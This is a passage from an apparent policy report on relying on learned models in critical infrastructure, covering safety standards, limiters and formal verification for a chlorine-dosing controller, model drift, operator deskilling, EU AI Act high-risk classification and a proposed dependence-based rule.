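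TR 5469 gives only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps design safety functions. The part with worked examples was a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

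Aviation has gone furthest towards a standard for machine learning, but the standard is late. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft and now gives December 31, 2026, as the target. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

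The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B, the levels where a failure could kill people. The FAA also worries that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to how the finished model performs. That concern seems even more relevant to utilities, which often buy finished products and may never see how the supplier trained them.

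EASA is also preparing its own rules. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it has proposed general standards for AI that assists people or works with them, and in June it extended its separate guidance to advanced automation. Extending the guidance doesn't settle how to certify such systems. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence, though its research ended in September 2024.

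Railways and nuclear plants are more conservative. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, listed AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at its higher safety levels. Under EN 50716, which replaced it in 2023, people are still expected to specify what safety software should do.

In 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a set of principles that starts from existing safety engineering. Nuclear engineers have long been wary of relying on any software alone. At Sizewell B in England, a computer-based system can shut down the reactor, and so can a second system built from magnetic circuits, which run no software.

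Writing about operational technology in general, CISA and its partners note that most international AI standards are written with office computing in mind. They warn against letting LLMs make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and because LLMs can invent plausible but false information.

Models have improved a lot since the agencies wrote this in December 2025, which weakens the first reason. Even a very good LLM is still difficult to assure. It accepts almost any text as input, so 3,000 tests cover a tiny part of what it might receive. Its answers may vary, and the vendor may replace the model before the tests are finished. An LLM that only writes the valve rule, like the one that wrote the tank's pump rules, is much easier to accept.

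### A limiter around the learned part

The usual design lets a learned model do the difficult work inside limits that simple software enforces, as in Google's data-centre cooling. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complicated controller runs the process as long as a simple, well-understood one can take over.

Chlorine dosing is a good example because both too much and too little can do harm. Some of the chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water, and the rest kills germs. The World Health Organization recommends that at least 0.5 milligrams per litre remain after 30 minutes. If today's water uses up 1.8 milligrams per litre, the right dose is 2.3.

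A learned model suggests a dose every five minutes, and a limiter applies three rules:

1. If the model gives no answer, use a conventional formula instead.
2. Raise any dose below 1.0 to 1.0, and cut any dose above 3.0 to 3.0.
3. Move no more than 0.2 from the previous dose towards the new one.

The table shows what happens if the dose starts at 2.3 and the model repeats the same suggestion for 20 minutes:

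| Model suggests | Dose after 20 minutes | Chlorine left in the water | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 | Correct |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Strong taste, but no dangerous overdose |
| Nothing; the formula gives 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Slightly high |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | None | Germs may survive |

The limiter protects well against absurd answers but poorly against wrong answers that are believable. A dose of 1.5 is within the limits and would be right on a day when the water used up only 1.0 milligram, and the limiter has no way to distinguish that day from one when the same dose is wrong.

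Tighter limits don't solve this. If the worst water of the year uses up 2.4 milligrams of chlorine, the minimum dose would have to be 2.9 to be always safe. The model could then choose only doses from 2.9 to 3.0, so it would be of little use. On a clean day, customers would get far more chlorine than they need.

A better safeguard is to measure the chlorine after the 30 minutes and switch to the conventional formula if the level is too low. By then, a plant that treats a million litres an hour has passed half a million litres through the dosing point, so it needs enough storage to hold that water back. The safeguard should also use a different sensor from the model's. If they share one that is stuck at 0.5, neither will detect the fault.

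The learned model also affects how often the plant needs its last safeguard, the valve that closes above 4 milligrams. Suppose the valve fails once in 1,000 demands. If a steady conventional controller needs it once a year, the expected time between uncontrolled overdoses is 1,000 years. If a learned controller without a good limiter needs it once a week, that falls to about 19 years with the same valve. This is why TR 5469 puts such a model at level C rather than D. At one demand a week, the valve would also fall under IEC 61508's hourly targets for functions in frequent use.

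### What can people prove?

For a limiter this small, a proof can guarantee that the dose stays within a range, which no number of tests could do. Suppose the previous dose was between 1.0 and 3.0. Rule 2 puts the new target in the same range, even when the target comes from the formula. Rule 3 then moves the dose part or all of the way to the target, so the dose stays in the range. If the first dose is 2.0, every later dose must therefore be between 1.0 and 3.0, whatever the model outputs.

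Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real code, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. It has been too much work for most software. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the program, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), an article from the developers of Dafny, a language for verified programs. The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

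AI has sharply reduced the human work needed for formal verification. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Theorem had earlier used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on verified software from one proof language to another. The company reports that this took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. Both projects come from companies that sell AI, but anyone with the proofs can check them by machine.

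The checker also removes the need to trust the AI that wrote a proof. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if an LLM produces nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the LLM tries again. He would even prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. This is a rare case where AI can make infrastructure safer without anyone depending on the AI afterwards.

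A proof covers only the property that people specify, though. The proof about the limiter doesn't show that the water is safe to drink. Some of the proofs for the 123 libraries are also limited to inputs up to a set size, such as those showing that test programs can't crash with a memory error. They don't show that the libraries do everything their users want. Engineers still have to specify the right property, and a proof of the wrong one could give false confidence.

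Engineers can prove things about neural networks too. Take a tiny network that sets a dose from two readings, flow *f* and cloudiness *c*, both scaled from 0 to 1:

- h₁ = max(0, f + c)
- h₂ = max(0, f − c)
- dose = 1 + h₁ − 0.5 × h₂

The engineers want to prove that the dose never falls below 0.8. A quick method bounds each part separately. With h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, the dose is between 0.5 and 3. The lower bound of 0.5 is too low to prove this, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and the two can't occur together.

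An exact method checks each case. If *f* is no larger than *c*, then h₂ is 0 and the dose is 1 + f + c. Otherwise, the dose is 1 + 0.5f + 1.5c. Neither dose can be less than 1, which proves the property.

Every extra "max" can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. Good programs can rule out most of these without checking each one. The networks that imitate the drone version of ACAS X are each about this size. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues used such a program to prove some safety properties of these networks and find inputs that violated others.

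Tools have improved since then, but the harder problem is knowing what to prove. An engineer can state that a dose must stay above 0.8, or that a forecast must not jump when the temperature changes by a tenth of a degree. Nobody can write an equation for "this is a pedestrian" or "this is tomorrow's demand", which is usually why people chose a learned model. A proof can show that a load forecast will never be negative, but not that it will be right.

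### Drift and refitting

All of this evidence describes one version of a model under the conditions its developers expected. If a new factory upstream changed the river, or the waterworks changed its filters, the dosing model would become less accurate even if its software stayed the same. The valve rule is less affected by such changes, because 4 milligrams of chlorine is too much in any river.

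Drift takes longer to detect when the correct answers arrive slowly. Suppose the dosing model normally makes a serious error 2% of the time and drift doubles that to 4%. If the alarm is set so that a model that hasn't drifted triggers it only 5% of the time, an operator would need roughly 400 independent checks to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That takes more than a year at one laboratory check a day, or about 16 days at one an hour. A load forecaster is easier to monitor because the actual demand is available every day without extra checks.

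The statistical checks that CISA and its partners suggest would flag unusual outputs, but 1.5 and 2.3 are both normal doses. Comparing the model's outputs with measured results, or with those of the conventional formula running alongside it, is more likely to reveal the problem.

Refitting the model on recent data usually improves its accuracy, but strictly speaking, the 3,000 tests no longer apply to the refitted model. The models behind ERCOT's battery forecasts are retrained every day, so no version gets more than a day of operating experience. That is reasonable for an advisory forecast with live readings to fall back on, but it would be very hard to justify for a safety function.

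Aviation regulators avoid the problem for now. The FAA's first approvals, for example, will cover only models that stay fixed after training. Operators then have to choose between a tested model that may be out of date and an up-to-date one that has had less testing. They can narrow the gap in testing by running every new version on a permanent set of difficult cases, such as storms and sensor faults, before it goes live. They can also run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks without letting it control anything.

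A verified limiter makes refitting the model much less risky, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the model and so holds for every future version. The model's mistakes within the limits may still change with each refit.

### The people who are supposed to take over

A safety argument often counts the operator as one more layer of protection. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation weakens this layer by taking over the routine work that keeps operators skilled while leaving them the rare and difficult cases.

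Skills may decline unevenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, and they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual map display. A waterworks operator might likewise remember how to turn the dosing valve by hand but be slow to work out the right dose.

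There is also some evidence about learned components specifically. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline. But the decline appeared within months of the clinics introducing the AI, and control systems stay in use for far longer than that.

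CISA and its partners recommend teaching staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses. Practice without the AI is probably at least as important. A waterworks could have its operators set the chlorine dose themselves for one shift a month, with the limiter still active and the model's suggestions recorded but hidden. Comparing the two sets of doses would show whether the operators could still take over, and might also reveal drift in the model.

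## Should oversight depend on whether a system counts as AI?

The EU's AI Act places extra legal requirements on some infrastructure software because it is AI. Other rules, such as the reliability standards for North America's power grid, depend on what would happen if a system failed, so they apply equally to learned models and hand-written code. Rules that cover only AI leave out the conventional programs behind most of the big failures so far, while rules based on consequences can leave regulators unaware of which models a service relies on. The best arrangement is probably to make operators disclose every learned component and to base the stricter requirements on how much a service depends on each one.

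### How infrastructure software becomes "high-risk" in the EU

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Suppliers and users of these systems must, for example, keep technical documentation and make sure people can oversee the systems, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Point 2 of the Act's Annex III, which covers infrastructure, lists AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

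That list is much shorter than the EU's eleven critical sectors. Annex III covers banks' credit scoring but expressly excludes fraud detection, even though card fraud scoring has almost no workable fallback. Weather forecasts made by machine learning aren't on the list either. Aircraft and trains have their own safety laws, which are supposed to incorporate the Act's requirements over time.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidance on the category, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). To fall within the category, a system must first meet the Act's definition of AI, so the disputes about regression and optimisers carry over. The operator must also be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under the 2022 directive on resilience, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, so the same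 program is outside the category at a waterworks without that status. Operators don't have to tell suppliers whether they have it, though they can demand high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. Most governments still had not carried out the directive in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*.

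The last condition is that the system is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, rewrote that definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

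The Commission's draft came out two months before the new definition and is narrower than it. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft requires a system to protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting dangerous situations, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. It leaves out systems that only support, inform or optimise, and those used solely for cybersecurity. Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, had asked for something similar in an earlier consultation, where it wanted the category to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms".

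The examples on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk are hard to fit into a single pattern. An AI water-pressure sensor and a translation tool that lets control-room staff talk to drivers are both high-risk, but a model that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is not. The Commission accepts that this model's errors could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it sees no direct link to harm. Detecting anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies as part of making decisions, and many real anomaly detectors would fit both descriptions.

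The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a campaign group, warned that some examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines could lead to inconsistent decisions, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. MLex's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* reports that business groups object that the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, it won't be binding.

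### A load forecaster and a dosing controller

Two learned components from earlier examples are a boosted-tree model that forecasts the next day's electricity demand and a neural network that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks.

| Question | Load forecaster | Dosing controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, though a simple regression might not be | Yes, unless it only speeds up an established optimisation method |
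| Does it serve a listed function? | Yes, electricity supply | Yes, water supply |
| Is the operator a designated critical entity? | Almost certainly, for a national grid operator | Probably for a large city, less likely for a small town |
| Is it a safety component? | No | Unclear |
| Is it high-risk? | No | Possibly |

The forecaster is easy to classify because the Service Desk lists AI that forecasts energy demand as out of scope. The Commission reasons that other systems handle the core safety functions. This fits the grid example, in which losing the forecast cost money but didn't cause a blackout. Because the forecaster is out of scope, its supplier has no duty under this part of the Act to tell a regulator that it exists.

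The Service Desk gives no example of a dosing controller. If the supplier advertises its controller as a way to cut chemical costs by 10%, that is performance optimisation, which the July regulation excludes. But too low a dose could let germs survive, so the exception for dangerous failures seems to apply.

The supplier could reply that the waterworks measures the chlorine again before the water leaves the plant and would catch the error. The Commission accepts a similar argument for a tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines, because existing safety systems work independently of it. If the argument also works for dosing, whether the controller is high-risk depends on whether the plant has a sensor for that final check. But the Commission makes the supplier responsible for classifying the product, and the supplier may not know what each customer has installed.

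A stranger argument for leaving the controller out is that the service depends on it too much. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being needed for it to function, and the Commission compares one of its examples to an emergency button. A dosing controller is part of the plant's normal running, so on this reading the Act could exempt it.

The July regulation makes it more likely that the controller is high-risk, because a binding exception for dangerous failures outweighs a recital and a draft. But a supplier could still credibly argue either way.

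### The dates, and the systems that escape them

Neither supplier has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union agreed to one in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for infrastructure systems in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

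Article 111(2) exempts systems on the market before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model. If a supplier sells its first dosing controller in November 2027, it can still sell identical ones in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, but it is unclear how many publicly owned utilities count as public authorities.

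It is also unclear whether retraining a model changes its design. The 2024 Act treats a "significant change" as roughly the same as a "substantial modification", which depends partly on what the supplier's original conformity assessment anticipated, and an exempt product never had one. A controller that retrains every night may behave quite differently after two years, but its supplier could still say the design is the same.

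An exemption like this has a practical basis, because operators can't replace every control system on one date. But services probably depend most on their oldest models, so the exemption covers many of the models that most need attention. It also gives suppliers a reason to avoid redesigning them.

### Rules that apply to any software

Two EU directives from 2022 cover infrastructure companies whether or not they use AI. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* notes that both remain in full force while companies wait for the AI rules.

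NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and water to manage risks to their computer systems, including by keeping backups, planning for crises and checking suppliers' security. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, then send more details within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. The same rule covers crashes in a bank's fraud model and in its ledger software.

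The directive on critical entities covers physical and organisational risks, from floods to sabotage. Designated companies must assess what could interrupt their service and take measures to keep it going. When governments choose these companies, they consider how many people use the service, which other sectors rely on it and whether there are alternatives. These criteria test dependence on the company as a whole, not on its software.

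NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American grid apply a test to individual devices. They cover a device if its loss, failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Companies then sort their systems into high, medium or low impact categories. A learned forecast that feeds five-minute dispatch could be covered, depending on the setup, while a forecast for tomorrow usually wouldn't be. Companies can't exclude a device just because the equipment it affects has a backup. The test therefore measures the harm a device could cause, whereas dependence, as this report has used the term so far, also accounts for any fallback.

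Such rules can be quite specific without mentioning a technology. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled and the operators got no warning that it had. A later NERC standard, TOP-010, requires grid operators to have a separate monitor that alerts staff when the alarm program fails. Such a monitor would work just as well for a learned alarm system that crashed.

Drift is the main gap in these rules. They would do nothing about a learned alarm system that kept running but had stopped recognising dangerous patterns. A dosing model that gets slightly worse each month causes no outage or sudden change for anyone to report, and its decline may not count as an "incident" until people fall ill. Records kept under NERC's rules on tracking software changes can show which version is installed, but the rules don't require anyone to check whether the model still suits current conditions.

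### Policy and proposals in the United States

Federal policy on AI in American infrastructure is mostly advice. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, and so is a 2024 Department of Homeland Security framework that suggested separate responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators. NIST has been working on a "Trustworthy AI Profile for Critical Infrastructure", according to Baker Botts' *AI Regulatory Update For Energy* (2026). NIST can't fine anyone for ignoring a profile, but a profile can become influential if buyers write it into contracts.

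Much of the recent activity concerns attacks that use AI against infrastructure, which a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates from failures of AI inside it. In August 2026 President Trump declared the security of the high-voltage grid a national emergency (Regan 2026, in *Powering the Future*). In November, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* made 18 recommendations after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition, an industry group whose members include sellers of security products, argues that attackers now use AI to target industrial controllers and that keeping services running should be a central aim of AI security policy. Its advice could also help with AI failures, since a waterworks needs the same manual controls whether an attacker or a bad model has disabled the automatic ones.

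The clearest exception to the voluntary approach is New York's order that utilities list all their uses of AI. A regulator that doesn't know how utilities use AI has to start by requiring them to disclose it.

In their December paper for Carnegie, Pendleton and colleagues argue that governments and companies should build resilience now, using established methods for managing risky technology, before embedded AI becomes too expensive to remove or fix. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cybersecurity problems they are still struggling with. The argument about cost is persuasive, and it counts against the EU's exemption for older systems. It is a weaker reason to impose detailed AI rules immediately, because nobody knows which services depend on AI enough to need them. Testing fallbacks doesn't require knowing this,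 because the tests are useful even if the dependence turns out to be small.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes designating the AI industry as critical infrastructure. It applies four criteria from CISA: whether the industry forms a coherent sector, whether its disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules fail to manage its risks, and whether it would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), ARI wants CISA to lead on the sector's cybersecurity, and the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

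Designation would bring federal help to data centres and AI companies. Other services' dependence on AI matters mainly under the second criterion, because an AI company's failure could be debilitating if essential services depended on it. There is little evidence that a failure would be debilitating in this way, since none of the services examined so far clearly lacks a fallback. ARI can also point to economic or national security harm, so its case doesn't depend entirely on the grid or the water supply.

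### The case for each approach

The best reason for AI-specific duties is that learned components fail in ways that rules for ordinary software weren't written to cover. The European Union lists unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, bias, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Engineers also lose some of their usual evidence, and no single operator can notice that many others rely on the same model.

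Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems built to handle uncertainty that statistics can represent do badly in cascading failures, which go beyond anything in their training. They recommend combining human and automated control, with limits on how far such systems can act alone. Conventional software has a similar weakness, as the failures at NATS and CrowdStrike showed.

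Five of the eight failures compared earlier involved no learned component, so a rule covering only AI would not have applied to them. This is the main argument for basing duties on what a system does and what happens if it fails. Aviation regulators examine the collision-avoidance table in ACAS X because of what it does, even though it may not count as AI.

A rule based on consequences also gives suppliers less reason to argue about labels. Under the AI Act, a supplier that describes its product's function as "optimisation" can sometimes keep the product outside the definition of AI or, if it is AI, keep it from counting as a safety component. But the July regulation lists "search and optimisation" among the types of AI that inspection bodies can assess, which makes the boundary even harder to predict.

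Suppose high-risk compliance would cost a supplier €200,000, an invented figure, and the company has a turnover of €40 million. The Act's maximum fine for most breaches of these duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and a smaller company faces whichever is lower, here €1.2 million. If *q* is the chance that a regulator catches and fines the supplier, calling the product "optimisation" saves money when:

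q × €1,200,000 < €200,000

That is true whenever *q* is below about 17%. In practice it might also be true at much higher values, because a company with a plausible legal argument is unlikely to receive the maximum fine. The supplier may even be acting in good faith.

The Commission's draft makes relabelling harder. A system's intended purpose depends on advertisements and sales materials as well as the manual, and a line in the terms of service can't exclude high-risk uses that the marketing promotes. A supplier that sells a controller as "AI that keeps your water safe" will struggle to convince a regulator that the controller is only meant to save chlorine, though the supplier can avoid this problem by changing its marketing.

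Under a rule based on consequences, the €200,000 is due whatever the supplier calls the product, so dropping the word "AI" saves no money. But the supplier or operator has a new incentive to call the product "advisory" or to claim a fallback that nobody has tested. These claims are easier to check than whether a regression is sophisticated enough to be AI, which a short test can't settle. An inspector can watch whether staff ever reject the model's advice, or ask the operator to switch the model off for an afternoon.

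### A combined rule

Disclosure and stricter duties need different triggers. A disclosure rule could cover any component whose numbers were set by fitting them to data, which avoids the word "AI" and includes old regressions. The stricter duties would depend on the grade of dependence and the harm an interruption could cause. They would apply to conventional software too, with a few additions for learned components.

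| Dependence | Duty for any software | Addition if it is learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: present but not used | None | List it |
| 2: advisory with a fallback | Run without it once a year and record what got worse | List it; compare its outputs with what happened |
| 3: closed-loop with a fallback | Test the fallback at full load; report serious failures | As above, plus notice of every refit and a check for drift |
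| 4: no workable fallback | Build a second method, or get the regulator's approval to continue without one | As above, plus an independent review of its data and tests |
| Unknown | Same as grade 4 until someone tests it | Same as grade 4 |

The load forecaster would appear on a list, and its operators would work without it on one planned day a year. The dosing controller would need a realistic test of its fallback formula and regular comparisons with laboratory results, even if its supplier called it an optimiser. The flight-plan program at NATS contained no learned component, but it would have come under the strictest duties because its manual fallback was far too slow.

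Duties should depend on the consequences of losing the function as well as on the grade. A city can usually manage without driverless taxis, even though the company that runs them can't operate without its models. A regulator could apply the table only where losing the function for a day would endanger people or interrupt an essential service, and ask for only the list in other cases.

The last row gives operators a reason to test. Without it, the cheapest policy would be not to test, since an operator that never switches its model off never discovers that it has no workable fallback. But the row could be harsh on small waterworks, which may have one engineer and no spare equipment. They would need more time, or help from a regulator or a larger neighbour.

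A complete list of models and weak fallbacks would also be useful to attackers. The AI Act deals with a similar problem by keeping high-risk infrastructure systems on national registers instead of in the public EU database. Regulators could likewise keep this list private and publish only totals, which would still be better than today's surveys.

This rule would put most of the work on operators, while the AI Act puts most of its high-risk duties on suppliers. Making operators responsible for managing dependence seems right, because they decide how to use the output and whether to keep the old method. But only the supplier can disclose the training data and any outside model, so operators would need a legal right to that information.

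### Ordering a model off

Market authorities in the EU can order suppliers to withdraw a dangerous AI system from sale or recall it, which can mean disabling it for existing customers. An authority can only use this power safely if it has some idea of what will happen when the system stops.

Suppose 100 waterworks use the same dosing model, and someone discovers a flaw that will take the supplier a month to fix. If the model stays on, each plant has a 0.5% chance of sending out badly treated water that month. If it goes off, plants with a workable fallback are safe, and each plant without one has an incident. Two plants have no workable fallback, but the authority doesn't know which. The expected number of incidents is:

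- Leave every model on: 100 × 0.005 = 0.5
- Switch every model off: 2
- Switch off 98 and leave the two plants without a fallback running: 2 × 0.005 = 0.01

If the authority knows only the total, it should leave a flawed model running everywhere. If it knows which two plants they are, it can cut expected incidents by a factor of 50 and send extra staff to both. If it doesn't even know the total, either decision could make the situation worse. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a tested list of fallbacks is worth having before an emergency.

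Without such a list, an authority could still switch the model off at a few plants at a time, starting with those that have plenty of treated water stored. An active attack might not leave enough time for that. The Pentagon gave commanders about six months to remove Anthropic's products, while the June order on Anthropic's newest models led to an immediate shutdown. The shutdown did little reported damage, probably because few companies relied on those models yet. The same order could be much riskier for a model that utilities had used for five years.

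Uncertainty about dependence can also protect a supplier. A company facing a recall can warn that taps will run dry, and the authority has no evidence to the contrary. Officials may then tolerate a fault they would otherwise have removed, or dismiss a warning that is true.

The effect of an order also depends on where the model runs. A tree ensemble on a utility's own computer keeps working after its supplier withdraws it, so a recall succeeds only if every operator removes the file, including operators who don't know they have it. If products call a model over the internet, its owner can stop it everywhere within minutes, and the utilities can't delay the shutdown. In that case, the order could require the owner to keep a restricted service running for operators that have shown they have no fallback.

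A pause in training new models is a much milder measure. Installed forecasters and controllers would keep running, provided the pause still allowed companies to fix security flaws and refit small models. A poorly drafted order that banned all training could stop a utility from updating its load forecaster while the weather or its customers' habits were changing. The forecasts would slowly become less accurate, and the utility might not realize that the order was why it was spending more on emergency power.
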